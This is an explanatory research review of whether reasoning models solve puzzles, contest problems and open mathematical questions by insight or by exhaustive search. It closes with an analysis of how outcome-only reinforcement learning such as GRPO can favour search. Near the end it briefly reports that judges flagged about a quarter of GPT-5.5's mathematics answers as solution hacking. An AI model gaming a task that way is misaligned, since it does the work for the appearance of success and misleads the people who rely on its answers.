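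Models were also poor at inventing questions with shortcuts. In 23 of 96 attempts, the best model, Qwen3-30B, produced a valid pair of questions, one with a shortcut and one without. Llama-3.1-8B produced only 2 valid pairs. GPT-4.1-mini proposed 1,980 × 2,050 as an easy multiplication because both numbers are near 2,000, then gave the rounded answer of 4,000,000 as exact, when the true answer is 4,059,000. These models can follow a shortcut but are bad at judging whether one exists, so telling them to look for shortcuts can hurt as well as help.

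*The Riddle Riddle* offers one explanation for this poor judgement. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version without using the trick. Some apparent insight may therefore be recall, which familiar wording can trigger even when the trick doesn't apply. The models in that study also answered without extended reasoning.

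In a much smaller study, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models for what psychologists call a mental set, the habit of sticking with a method that has worked before even when a quicker one is available. They gave the models twelve sums. In six, a number appears on both sides and cancels, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The other six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, need the full calculation. If models form mental sets, doing the long sums first should make them slower to use the shortcut. But whatever the order, the models took three steps when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and one when it didn't. Haq and colleagues interpret the extra steps as a mental set, but a simpler explanation is that the models did what the prompt asked.

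### Asking for the idea first

Another approach is to ask a model for the key idea before it starts work. In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1 competition problems that require a proof and asked them to name the core techniques, such as a theorem to apply or an auxiliary object to construct. OpenAI's o3-mini then graded whether the suggestions were specific, accurate and complete. Both models mostly gave vague or shallow suggestions, and named one or two of the easier ideas but missed more central ones.

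Wang and colleagues conclude that recognising the core techniques is the main bottleneck in writing proofs. However, they ran the models in a non-thinking mode, because they expected a model allowed to reason at length to work through the whole proof and then summarise it. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the models could find the techniques by reasoning for longer. It also depends on a single LLM judge.

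Their other evidence is a proof by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model was most uncertain about its next word at the points where it introduced a new technique. They argue that if the chance of choosing each correct technique is below some small number δ, and a proof needs k of them, then the chance of a complete proof is at most δ^k. For example, if δ is 0.3 and the proof needs three techniques, that chance is under 3%. But uncertainty at such a point doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unlikely to choose a technique that works, since several might.

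Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, found that asking for ideas first can help even when they come from the same model. They collected competition problems that a model had failed to solve in 100 attempts. They then had it list up to ten ideas for each problem and make new attempts with one of those ideas as a hint. For comparison, it also made the same number of new attempts without hints. They measured pass@50, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is correct:

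| Qwen2.5 model, using its own ideas | Without ideas | With ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| 3B | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| 7B | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| 14B | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| 32B | 11.8% | 18.4% |

Each model had its own set of hard problems, so the rows aren't comparable. The three larger models gained seven or eight points from hints they had written themselves. They could already produce useful ideas but hadn't done so in ordinary attempts. The two smallest models gained almost nothing.

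Although the 32B model failed to look for ideas on some problems, it evidently couldn't find them on others. Labiad and colleagues trained a separate 7B model to write hints for it and tested the pair on 1,000 other problems that the 32B model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Without hints, the 32B model solved 19.0% of them in 128 new attempts. With the trained model's hints, it solved 39.2%, which was also more than it solved with ideas it had written itself.

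Reasoning models may also settle on an approach too early. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) analysed 192,000 traces from 18 models. The models usually started building a solution before working out what kind of problem they had. In successful attempts, both people and models first identified the problem's important features and constraints. Most of the seven reasoning models studied in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reflected on and checked a solution more often than they explored several.

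Li and colleagues then gave models an outline of the order of steps in successful attempts. This raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, but made weaker models less accurate. Unlike brainteasers, these problems don't have a hidden short solution, so the result is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. But it matches the arithmetic results, where general advice about method also helped only the more capable models.

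One reason advice fails weaker models is that they can't always carry it out. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, extracted strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems and gave them one at a time to two small reasoning models. Strategies that had worked in the original solution often didn't help. The human solutions relied more on symmetry and geometric constructions, and the model solutions more on algebra and coordinates. Hints from human solutions tended to work better when a change of viewpoint simplified the problem at once, as with similar triangles or prime factorisation. Hints from model solutions were often more useful for case analysis and coordinate methods. On one problem, a human strategy and a model strategy each failed alone but worked together. These results suggest another reason why V3 might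 keep using brute force on a Braingle puzzle after a hint. It may understand the idea but be unable to turn it into a finished solution.

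## Does the pattern hold in harder mathematics and in programming?

Exhaustive search can solve many brainteasers, if clumsily, but it usually fails on harder problems, so a model that relied on it there would give wrong answers. In 2025 tests, models did poorly on problems that require an insight, but the models that failed were more often guessing or following a wrong idea than working through every case. In 2026, models proved research results that exhaustive search could hardly have reached. These proofs show that the best models can find ideas, but they don't show how often those models search when they don't need to.

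### When the familiar method stops working

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to distinguish insight from laborious work. A program generates its problems from 40 templates, on topics from algebra to logic puzzles. In the part called "transformative", models are trained on problems that a familiar method solves, then tested on similar-looking problems where that method fails or becomes unmanageable.

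In one practice problem, the solver counts the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. There are six ways to divide the five places among the letters, and adding up the arrangements for each gives 130 words. In the matching test problem, the words have length n and there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The list of cases now grows with n, but only three of the 3^n words are impossible, the ones that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

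In another pair, the practice problem is to solve a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients. A standard theorem gives a finite list of fractions that could be solutions, and the solver tries them in turn. The test problem is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

Here the theorem leaves only 1, 2, 4 and their negatives to try, and none of them works, so this search can't find a root. The insight is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which reduces the equation to t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Both give x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5), or about 0.196.

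Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 practice problems. Its accuracy on familiar problems rose, by 56 percentage points for finding the rank of a matrix. Its accuracy on the transformative problems stayed low, often at 0%. It gained 10 points on them in one of the seven settings, but it was still using the naive method, which worked because those variants were easy enough. Training lowered its accuracy on the transformative matrix-rank problems from 70% to 40%.

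The matrix result suggests that training a small model on one method can make it worse at problems that need another. But every training problem favoured the familiar method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of using such a narrow set of problems.

The study tested the larger reasoning models on ordinary problems of increasing difficulty. One task was finding the rank of a matrix, for which the standard method is a long but mechanical calculation. In R1's wrong answers, calculation took up about 65% of the trace at the easiest level but less than 40% by level 7, while guesses about the answer took up more. The calculations R1 did carry out became more accurate as the problems got harder. This pattern doesn't fit a general preference for brute force, because R1 did less of the arithmetic when the problems required more.

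### Programming problems that turn on an observation

Unlike Braingle puzzles, programming contests discourage brute force, because a program must pass hidden tests within a time limit and a correct but slow search usually fails. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 contest problems and had medallists from international programming contests label each one by what makes it hard.

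Some problems mainly test knowledge. In one, contestants get two strings of 0s and 1s, each up to a million characters long, and must find the fewest changes that would make the shorter string appear inside the longer. Checking every position could take about 250 billion comparisons, far too many for the three-second limit. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool, counts the mismatches at every position in tens of millions of steps. A contestant who knows it only has to write the code correctly. Other problems mainly test logic and need a long, careful derivation but no sudden insight.

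Problems in the third group depend on an observation. In one example, Alice and Bob take turns painting pairs of neighbouring cells white in a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and the first player who can't move loses. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the counts are equal, only the stretches of alternating colours matter. The solver uses a program to calculate the value of every short stretch, then notices that the values eventually repeat every 34 cells. The final program is under twenty lines long, but it relies on a pattern the solver found in the output of a brute-force calculation.

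With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its contest rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. But most models were rated below 1500 on several kinds of observation problem, including game theory, and much higher on knowledge and logic problems. Human ratings varied less across kinds of problem.

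The models seem strong at laborious work and weak at insight, but their poor results on case work are an exception. In case work, the solver has to identify every case and handle it correctly. Every model except o4-mini-high scored below 1500 on these problems, and they often failed by missing unusual cases. Zheng and colleagues class case work as observation-heavy, but it should also suit a solver that methodically enumerates cases.

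They also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, with 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the people did and 25 fewer in turning the logic into code, so its typical failure was a competent implementation of a wrong idea.

Extended reasoning helped less with problems that depend on insight, such as those in game theory. R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points above V3's in combinatorics, but its advantage in game theory was one of its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse at game theory with extended reasoning than without. Repeated attempts were more useful. Giving o4-mini, at its medium setting, ten attempts at each problem raised its overall rating from 1793 to 2334, and game theory was among the categories that gained most. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to educated guessing,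 because a solver can often guess the conclusion such a problem depends on without proving it.

Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025), in *EEFSUVA*, found that a model can also substitute memory for insight. They tested two models on little-known Olympiad problems from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, chosen because each needs a nonstandard step. GPT-5 Thinking solved 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none. In its working on one problem, Gemini cited a formula from the official shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, apparently because it mistook the problem for a similar one. A search of small cases might have exposed the mistake.

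These scores are now out of date. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians ran a challenge in February 2026 with ten research-level questions, chosen because their answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Entrants had a week, and AI models solved more than half of them.

### A short proof that sixteen models missed

In the summer of 2025, Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, gave 16 models a problem in group theory whose solution had been online since 2017. A group is a set of elements that can be multiplied and inverted, though the order of multiplication may matter. In this one, every element is a product of x, y and their inverses, and

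xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y.

The problem is to prove that the group contains only the identity element, 1. Each model had one attempt, and all 16 failed.

The proof takes a few lines. The first equation means that xy²x⁻¹ = y³, so putting an even power of y between x and x⁻¹ multiplies its exponent by 3/2. Starting from y⁸, this can be done three times:

- once gives y¹²
- twice gives y¹⁸
- three times gives y²⁷, so x³y⁸x⁻³ = y²⁷.

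The second equation gives x³ = yx²y⁻¹. Substituting this into x³y⁸x⁻³ gives y(x²y⁸x⁻²)y⁻¹, which is y¹⁸. So y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and y⁹ = 1. Starting from y⁴ instead, two steps give x²y⁴x⁻² = y⁹ = 1, so y⁴ = 1. Since 9 and 4 have no common factor, y = 1. The second equation then becomes x² = x³, so x = 1.

The trick is to start from y⁸, the smallest power that can be multiplied by 3/2 three times. Someone who sees why needs no search, but without that insight it is possible to combine the equations at random for a long time. Frieder and Hart suspect that this makes the problem hard for models. They suggest that models make algebraic errors before reaching the right identity, or that training doesn't teach them to search deeply enough. If so, the models needed either more insight or more search.

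The failed proofs, though, rely on invalid shortcuts and don't look like exhausted searches. o3's proof uses the fact that xy²x⁻¹ is a power of y, then assumes without justification that xyx⁻¹ must be one too, and from there quickly reaches the right conclusion. o4-mini-high made a similar mistake.

The test ended on 3 August 2025, so it covers none of the models released since. Frieder and Hart expected developers to soon adapt models to solve the problem. If a newer model solved it now, the result would be hard to interpret, because the solution was already public and the paper has drawn attention to the problem.

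### An algorithm that avoids checking every case

One of the best-known AI proofs of 2026 is about brute-force search. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Brute force means checking all 2^n settings. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

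In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and no allowance for the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is still about 97% of n. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the main method that people already use in practice.

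According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The algorithm avoids an exhaustive search that many specialists had believed unavoidable. The paper's 92 references include work on tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. These suggest that the argument borrows from algebra rather than checking a long list of cases, though a reference list is only indirect evidence.

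The token count is harder to interpret. Fourteen million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels, so the model did a great deal of work. But we can't tell from the count how many approaches it tried and dropped, and a person might also fill notebooks before finding a good idea.

People soon found simpler proofs. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions that gave up the best bounds for simplicity. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible constructions.

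The speed of these simplifications is evidence against brute force. A proof that rests on thousands of separate cases is usually hard to shorten because it has no central idea to extract. People's first proofs are often messy too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs. Irit Dinur later found a combinatorial proof that is much better known.

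### Could a model have searched for the counterexamples?

There is more reason to suspect brute force when a model disproves a conjecture by finding a counterexample, because a program can generate candidates and test them. Several of the results from the summer of 2026 were disproofs. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists the disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

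The most striking case was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was that if a determinant built from such a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map must undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample. Checking such a counterexample is routine and involves calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

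Finding such an example is harder. Even with only three variables, polynomials of degree at most five, and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 maps to try. According to the essay *Brute intelligence*, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example "appears like a massive miracle" and was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The Algorithmic Bridge infers that some creativity must have been involved.

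Tao based his judgement on the size of the search, without relying on knowledge of how the model worked. That size makes a blind search very unlikely, but the model may still have guessed a promising form for the map and then tried many examples of that form, much as in the human solution to the prime-digits puzzle.

The unit distance problem is a cleaner case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number never grows as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how GPT-5.5 Pro refuted this in May 2026. The model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, with ε around 10^−38.

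No search over arrangements of points could have found this refutation. The conjecture is about growth as n increases without limit, so refuting it requires an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that covers all of them. With ε this small, n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 3 × 10^37 digits. The key step connected a question about points in the plane with a distant branch of mathematics. That reframes the problem, so the solution is creative by the definition that Han and colleagues used for puzzles.

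### What mathematicians doubt

Experts can't always find a recognisable idea in an AI proof. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by Henry Yuen, discusses an OpenAI proof about games in which the players share entangled quantum particles. Yuen couldn't connect its calculations to any wider theory and, after an hour of questioning ChatGPT, still had "no idea" what the proof reveals about quantum information. Yuen also found the write-up disappointing.

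This is the closest of these cases to a long calculation without an insight. But Yuen would like to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar, so the idea may come from a field that Yuen doesn't know. Someone can check every line of an argument without seeing the idea behind it, and Fortnow had a similar experience with a human proof. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent hours checking a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing", and he only really understood the result years later, through a different proof.

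Fortnow thinks that settling P versus NP "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own", although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), written after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than brute force, which here means trying every group of 300. P versus NP asks whether fast methods exist for this and thousands of equivalent problems.

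Fortnow's and Tao's views are compatible. Tao argues that a blind search would almost certainly have missed the Jacobian example. Fortnow asks for techniques that nobody has yet, which is a much higher standard. The unit distance proof doesn't meet that standard because it used existing tools, but it involved much more than checking cases.

### Long proof files and long lists of problems

OpenAI published its 3-SAT proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The length of a Lean file mostly reflects how much detail the language requires, though a long file can look like brute force. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a proof about randomised algorithms that comes down to a single formula. One step needs n^k · 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which is false for some small values of n (every n from 2 to 9 when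 k = 3). Everyone ignores those values on paper, but in Lean they need their own argument.

Another step is the claim that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly. Fortnow considers this so obvious that he left it out of his 2025 write-up of the proof, but he found it very complicated to formalise. Conversely, a very short Lean file can contain an exhaustive check, because Lean has a one-word command that settles some finite claims by running through the cases. People and models also often write the formal version after they have found the argument, so a Lean file doesn't reliably show how they found it.

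The number of problems a developer tries is also no evidence of the method used on each one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that together solved 372 open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it received, which implies that it received more than 3,700. A model that tries this many problems could still look for a neat idea in each, while a model that tries only one could enumerate every case.

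Published proofs come from the minority of problems on which the model's approach worked, so they are a poor guide to how often it finds a good idea. The famous results also get the most attention from people who might simplify them. *Even more on AI and math*, an essay by a researcher whose open problem AI had solved, predicts that people won't have the capacity to find more understandable versions of all the new proofs. Many proofs may therefore stay long even if short arguments exist.

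A model that can find deep ideas can still use brute-force search on easier problems. GPT-5.5 Pro refuted Erdős's conjecture with number theory, but Ren and colleagues' judges flagged about a quarter of GPT-5.5's mathematics answers as solution hacking.

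## Why might rewarding only the final answer favour exhaustive search?

Han and colleagues suggest that the unnecessary brute force they found could arise because "the training objective is aimed at optimizing the final answer accuracy", not at creative solutions or correct reasoning. They didn't test this explanation. They studied only finished models, so their results can't show what training did.

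The suggestion is also incomplete, because an outcome reward scores all correct answers the same and so can't favour search over insight by itself. It could still push a model towards search if search gets the right answer more often, if the model already searches more than it looks for insights, or if long answers aren't penalised.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

Han and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as their example. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 of these problems, ranging from exam questions to international Olympiad problems, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to verify. It also used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with four to eight options, and 15,000 logic problems. The logic problems included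 multiple-choice brainteasers and the 24 game, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24.

Many of these problems suit a solver that tries possibilities. The 24 game has at most 7,680 combinations (24 orders for the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), and a multiple-choice question has at most eight options. DeepSeek excluded proofs, which often have to cover infinitely many cases and so can't be completed by checking each one.

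DeepSeek did consider grading the working as well, using a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step. It gives three reasons for deciding against this:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people can't label enough of them.
- The model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

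DeepSeek also suspected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

Grading the steps for correctness might not have discouraged brute force either, because an exhaustive search can consist entirely of correct steps, each ruling out one case. To discourage it, the grader would have to score how much each step achieves, which is harder to judge than whether the step is correct. Another option is to change the reward for whole attempts. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to correct attempts that use an uncommon strategy.

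### Every token gets the same credit

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The result is the attempt's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, eight find the answer by search, two find it by an insight, and six are wrong. The mean reward is 10/16, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.77, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.29. A negative advantage makes an attempt's text less likely.

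The formula doesn't take into account how an attempt reached its answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model tries nine wrong numbers before finding the right one, the wrong guesses get the same credit as the right one. A model that has an excellent idea but makes a mistake in the final multiplication is penalised as much for the idea as for the mistake.

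Each of the eight searches gets the same credit as each of the two insightful attempts, so the searches get four times as much credit in total.

### Search may simply work more often

The simplest reason an outcome reward might favour search is that search succeeds more often. Han and colleagues note that people often turn to brute force when they can't see a solution, because checking a guess is usually easier than deriving the answer. Models can check far more guesses than people can.

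Suppose a model makes a mistake on one case in a thousand when it searches, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. It will get through 100 cases without a mistake about 90% of the time. Suppose there is also a more elegant approach, but the model finds the key idea and uses it correctly only 40% of the time. Search is the more reliable method until there are about 900 cases to check.

A simple model of training shows what happens next. Give each method a score, called a logit, and let the method's probability be proportional to e raised to that score. A policy-gradient step changes the scores in the direction that most increases the average reward. If the step size is 1, it adds

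p(r − J)

to each method's score, where p is the method's current probability, r is its average reward, and J is the average reward over all attempts. If the model starts by using each method half the time, J is 0.65. The score for search rises by 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.125, and the score for insight falls by the same amount. After one step, the model searches 56% of the time.

Search is more reliable when answers are short and easy to check. A solver looking for a number can test each candidate against the clues, so it can usually stop at the right one. The reward also doesn't require the solver to rule out other answers. In the Sandy and Sue puzzle, a model could stop at the answer, about halfway through the cases, and still get full reward. The algebraic solution also proves that the answer is unique, but the model gets no extra reward for the proof.

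Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce an unreliable method. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns full reward a quarter of the time, so if the model's only other approach succeeds less often, training will favour guessing.

### An early lead grows

Search can also win when it is no more reliable than insight. Suppose both methods always give the right answer when the model uses them. The model searches in half of its attempts, uses the insight in a tenth, and gets the remaining four tenths wrong in some other way. The average reward is 0.6, so one step of size 1 changes the scores as follows:

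- **Search:** 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.20
- **Insight:** 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.04
- **Wrong attempts:** 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to its change, then rescaled so that all three add up to 1. The results are 0.593, 0.101 and 0.306. Search was 5 times as likely as insight before the step and is 5.87 times as likely after it.

The same calculation can be repeated from each new starting point:

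| Steps | Search | Insight | Wrong | Search relative to insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.101 | 0.306 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.098 | 0.233 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.798 | 0.083 | 0.119 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 44 |

In the first step, both methods become more common and wrong attempts become less common. From the second step, insight's share falls, even though it has never given a wrong answer. Each step multiplies the ratio of search to insight by e raised to (p for search − p for insight) × (1 − J), so the ratio grows whenever search is more common than insight and some attempts still fail.

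Several papers derive this feedback. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to each option's update being multiplied by that option's probability, so a slightly more likely option gets a larger update even when the rewards are equal. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, eventually put all the probability on one option, even if several are equally good. The proof assumes small steps and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

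*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect in a toy simulation with three correct answers. The larger the initial gap between their probabilities, the faster and more predictably one answer took over. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, emphasise that the reward itself doesn't favour this concentration. Once every attempt is correct, any mixture of methods earns the same reward. Concentration comes from the way training updates the model, and the winner is the correct option that started with the highest probability.

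They also show why a neglected method is hard to recover. The model learns only from its own attempts, so a method it rarely uses is rarely credited. In a group of 16 attempts, a method with a 10% probability per attempt has an 81% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 15% for a method with a 1% probability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the first move of a solution, where a small early difference can determine which routes the model keeps using. Both teams also report narrowing of this kind in trained models.

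Training can't reward an insight that the model never produces. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from a problem through reinforcement learning if it can't produce a single correct attempt.

GRPO can give an early success on a hard problem extra influence. If half of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9. Without the division by σ, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.94, so the division widens the gap. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. If the only success came from a lucky search, the update would strongly reinforce the search.

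### What limits the early lead

The simple model probably exaggerates how completely one method would take over. In the example, insight still has a probability of 1% after about 500 steps, because the updates shrink as wrong attempts become rare. In real training, a group of attempts that are all correct produces no update. After ten steps in the example, 37% of groups of 16 would be all correct.

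Developers can also penalise a model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which helps it keep its original mix of methods. This penalty would have had a weak effect on R1-Zero, because DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

A more basic problem is that the example treats search as a single option with a probability of 0.5. A model can search in many orders and describe the search in many ways, while an insight may have one standard form. Suppose the search attempts are split equally among ten versions, each with a probability of 0.05, and training adjusts each version separately. The insight, at 0.1, is now the most likely single correct option. After one training step, search as a whole falls from 5 times as likely as the insight to 4.9 times, and after enough steps the insight becomes more likely than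 all the search versions combined.

Real models fall between these two cases. Different versions of a search share words and patterns, so reinforcing one probably makes the others more likely too. The derivations don't establish how strong this effect is. d'Aliberti and colleagues explicitly leave it out of their model, along with the penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

### Length costs little

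Exhaustive search usually takes more text than a solution based on an insight, and a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't penalise the extra length. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 updates and up to 65,536 after that. Accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

The choice of algorithm may also have removed a pressure against long attempts. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model, so longer attempts build up a larger penalty. DeepSeek says this may implicitly discourage length. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward and adds it to the training objective separately.

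R1 generally writes more on harder problems. It uses fewer than 100 tokens to add 1 and 1. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek admits that R1 still overthinks some simple questions.

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, as they write it, also has a bias related to length. It divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in the attempt. This has opposite effects on right and wrong answers:

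| | 300 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | Strong encouragement for each token | Encouragement 100 times weaker |
| Wrong attempt | Strong penalty for each token | Penalty 100 times weaker |

The bias therefore favours short attempts among correct ones, which should help insight, and long attempts among wrong ones. It softens the penalty for long searches that fail, so a model could keep making them for longer than it otherwise would, but it doesn't explain why successful searches spread.

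To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0. They compared GRPO with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by σ. Responses grew longer under both as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the gains in reward slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. Wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. So some of the growth in length that people had taken for more sophisticated reasoning was probably a side effect of GRPO's formula.

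Two other papers support this account of the bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports longer outputs when a related method trains on both correct and incorrect attempts than when it trains only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to shorten responses when it trains only on correct attempts and lengthen them when it trains only on incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

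It is less clear how much the bias affected R1, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole and doesn't show a division by length. Dr. GRPO fixes the bias, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when responses get longer without getting more accurate. With the fix, training neither favours nor penalises longer responses, as with any reward that ignores length.

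None of this work separates long searches from other kinds of long response, so longer responses during training are weak evidence that the model is learning to search exhaustively.

### When the same reward favours insight

Each of these effects can also work in favour of insight, without any change to the reward.

If there are 3,000 cases to check instead of 100, the model that gets one case in a thousand wrong completes the search correctly only 5% of the time, while the insight still works 40% of the time. Starting from an even split, one training step now cuts the share of attempts that use search from 50% to 46%. With enough cases, search almost never succeeds, so training rewards other methods that do.

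A token limit has a similar effect. If checking a case takes 20 tokens, R1-Zero could check about 1,600 cases under its first limit and 3,300 under its second. Trying all 142,857 values in Sandy and Sue would take nearly 3 million tokens, so training under those limits couldn't have rewarded a written-out search of that size. R1 also couldn't use outside tools such as a calculator. A model that can run code can check every value with a few lines, so giving models such tools during training could encourage more search, even though the reward for a correct answer stays the same.

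For programming problems, an outcome reward can penalise brute force, as the tests in contests do. DeepSeek ran the model's programs on hidden tests that assessed speed as well as correctness, so the reward depended partly on the method each program used. The tests assessed only the program, though, and the model could still have found a fast algorithm by trying many ideas in its reasoning trace.

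Insight can also start with the lead. If the model initially uses the insight in half of its attempts and search in a tenth, the numbers in the worked example swap places, and insight goes from 5 times as likely as search to 5.87 times. This could easily happen with a standard trick the model has seen many times, such as factoring the difference of two squares.

Outcome reward therefore doesn't depend on the method used. Whether it encourages or discourages exhaustive search depends on the problems, the limits and the model's initial tendencies. Han and colleagues' suggestion is reasonable for puzzles with few cases and short answers, but it doesn't follow from the reward alone.

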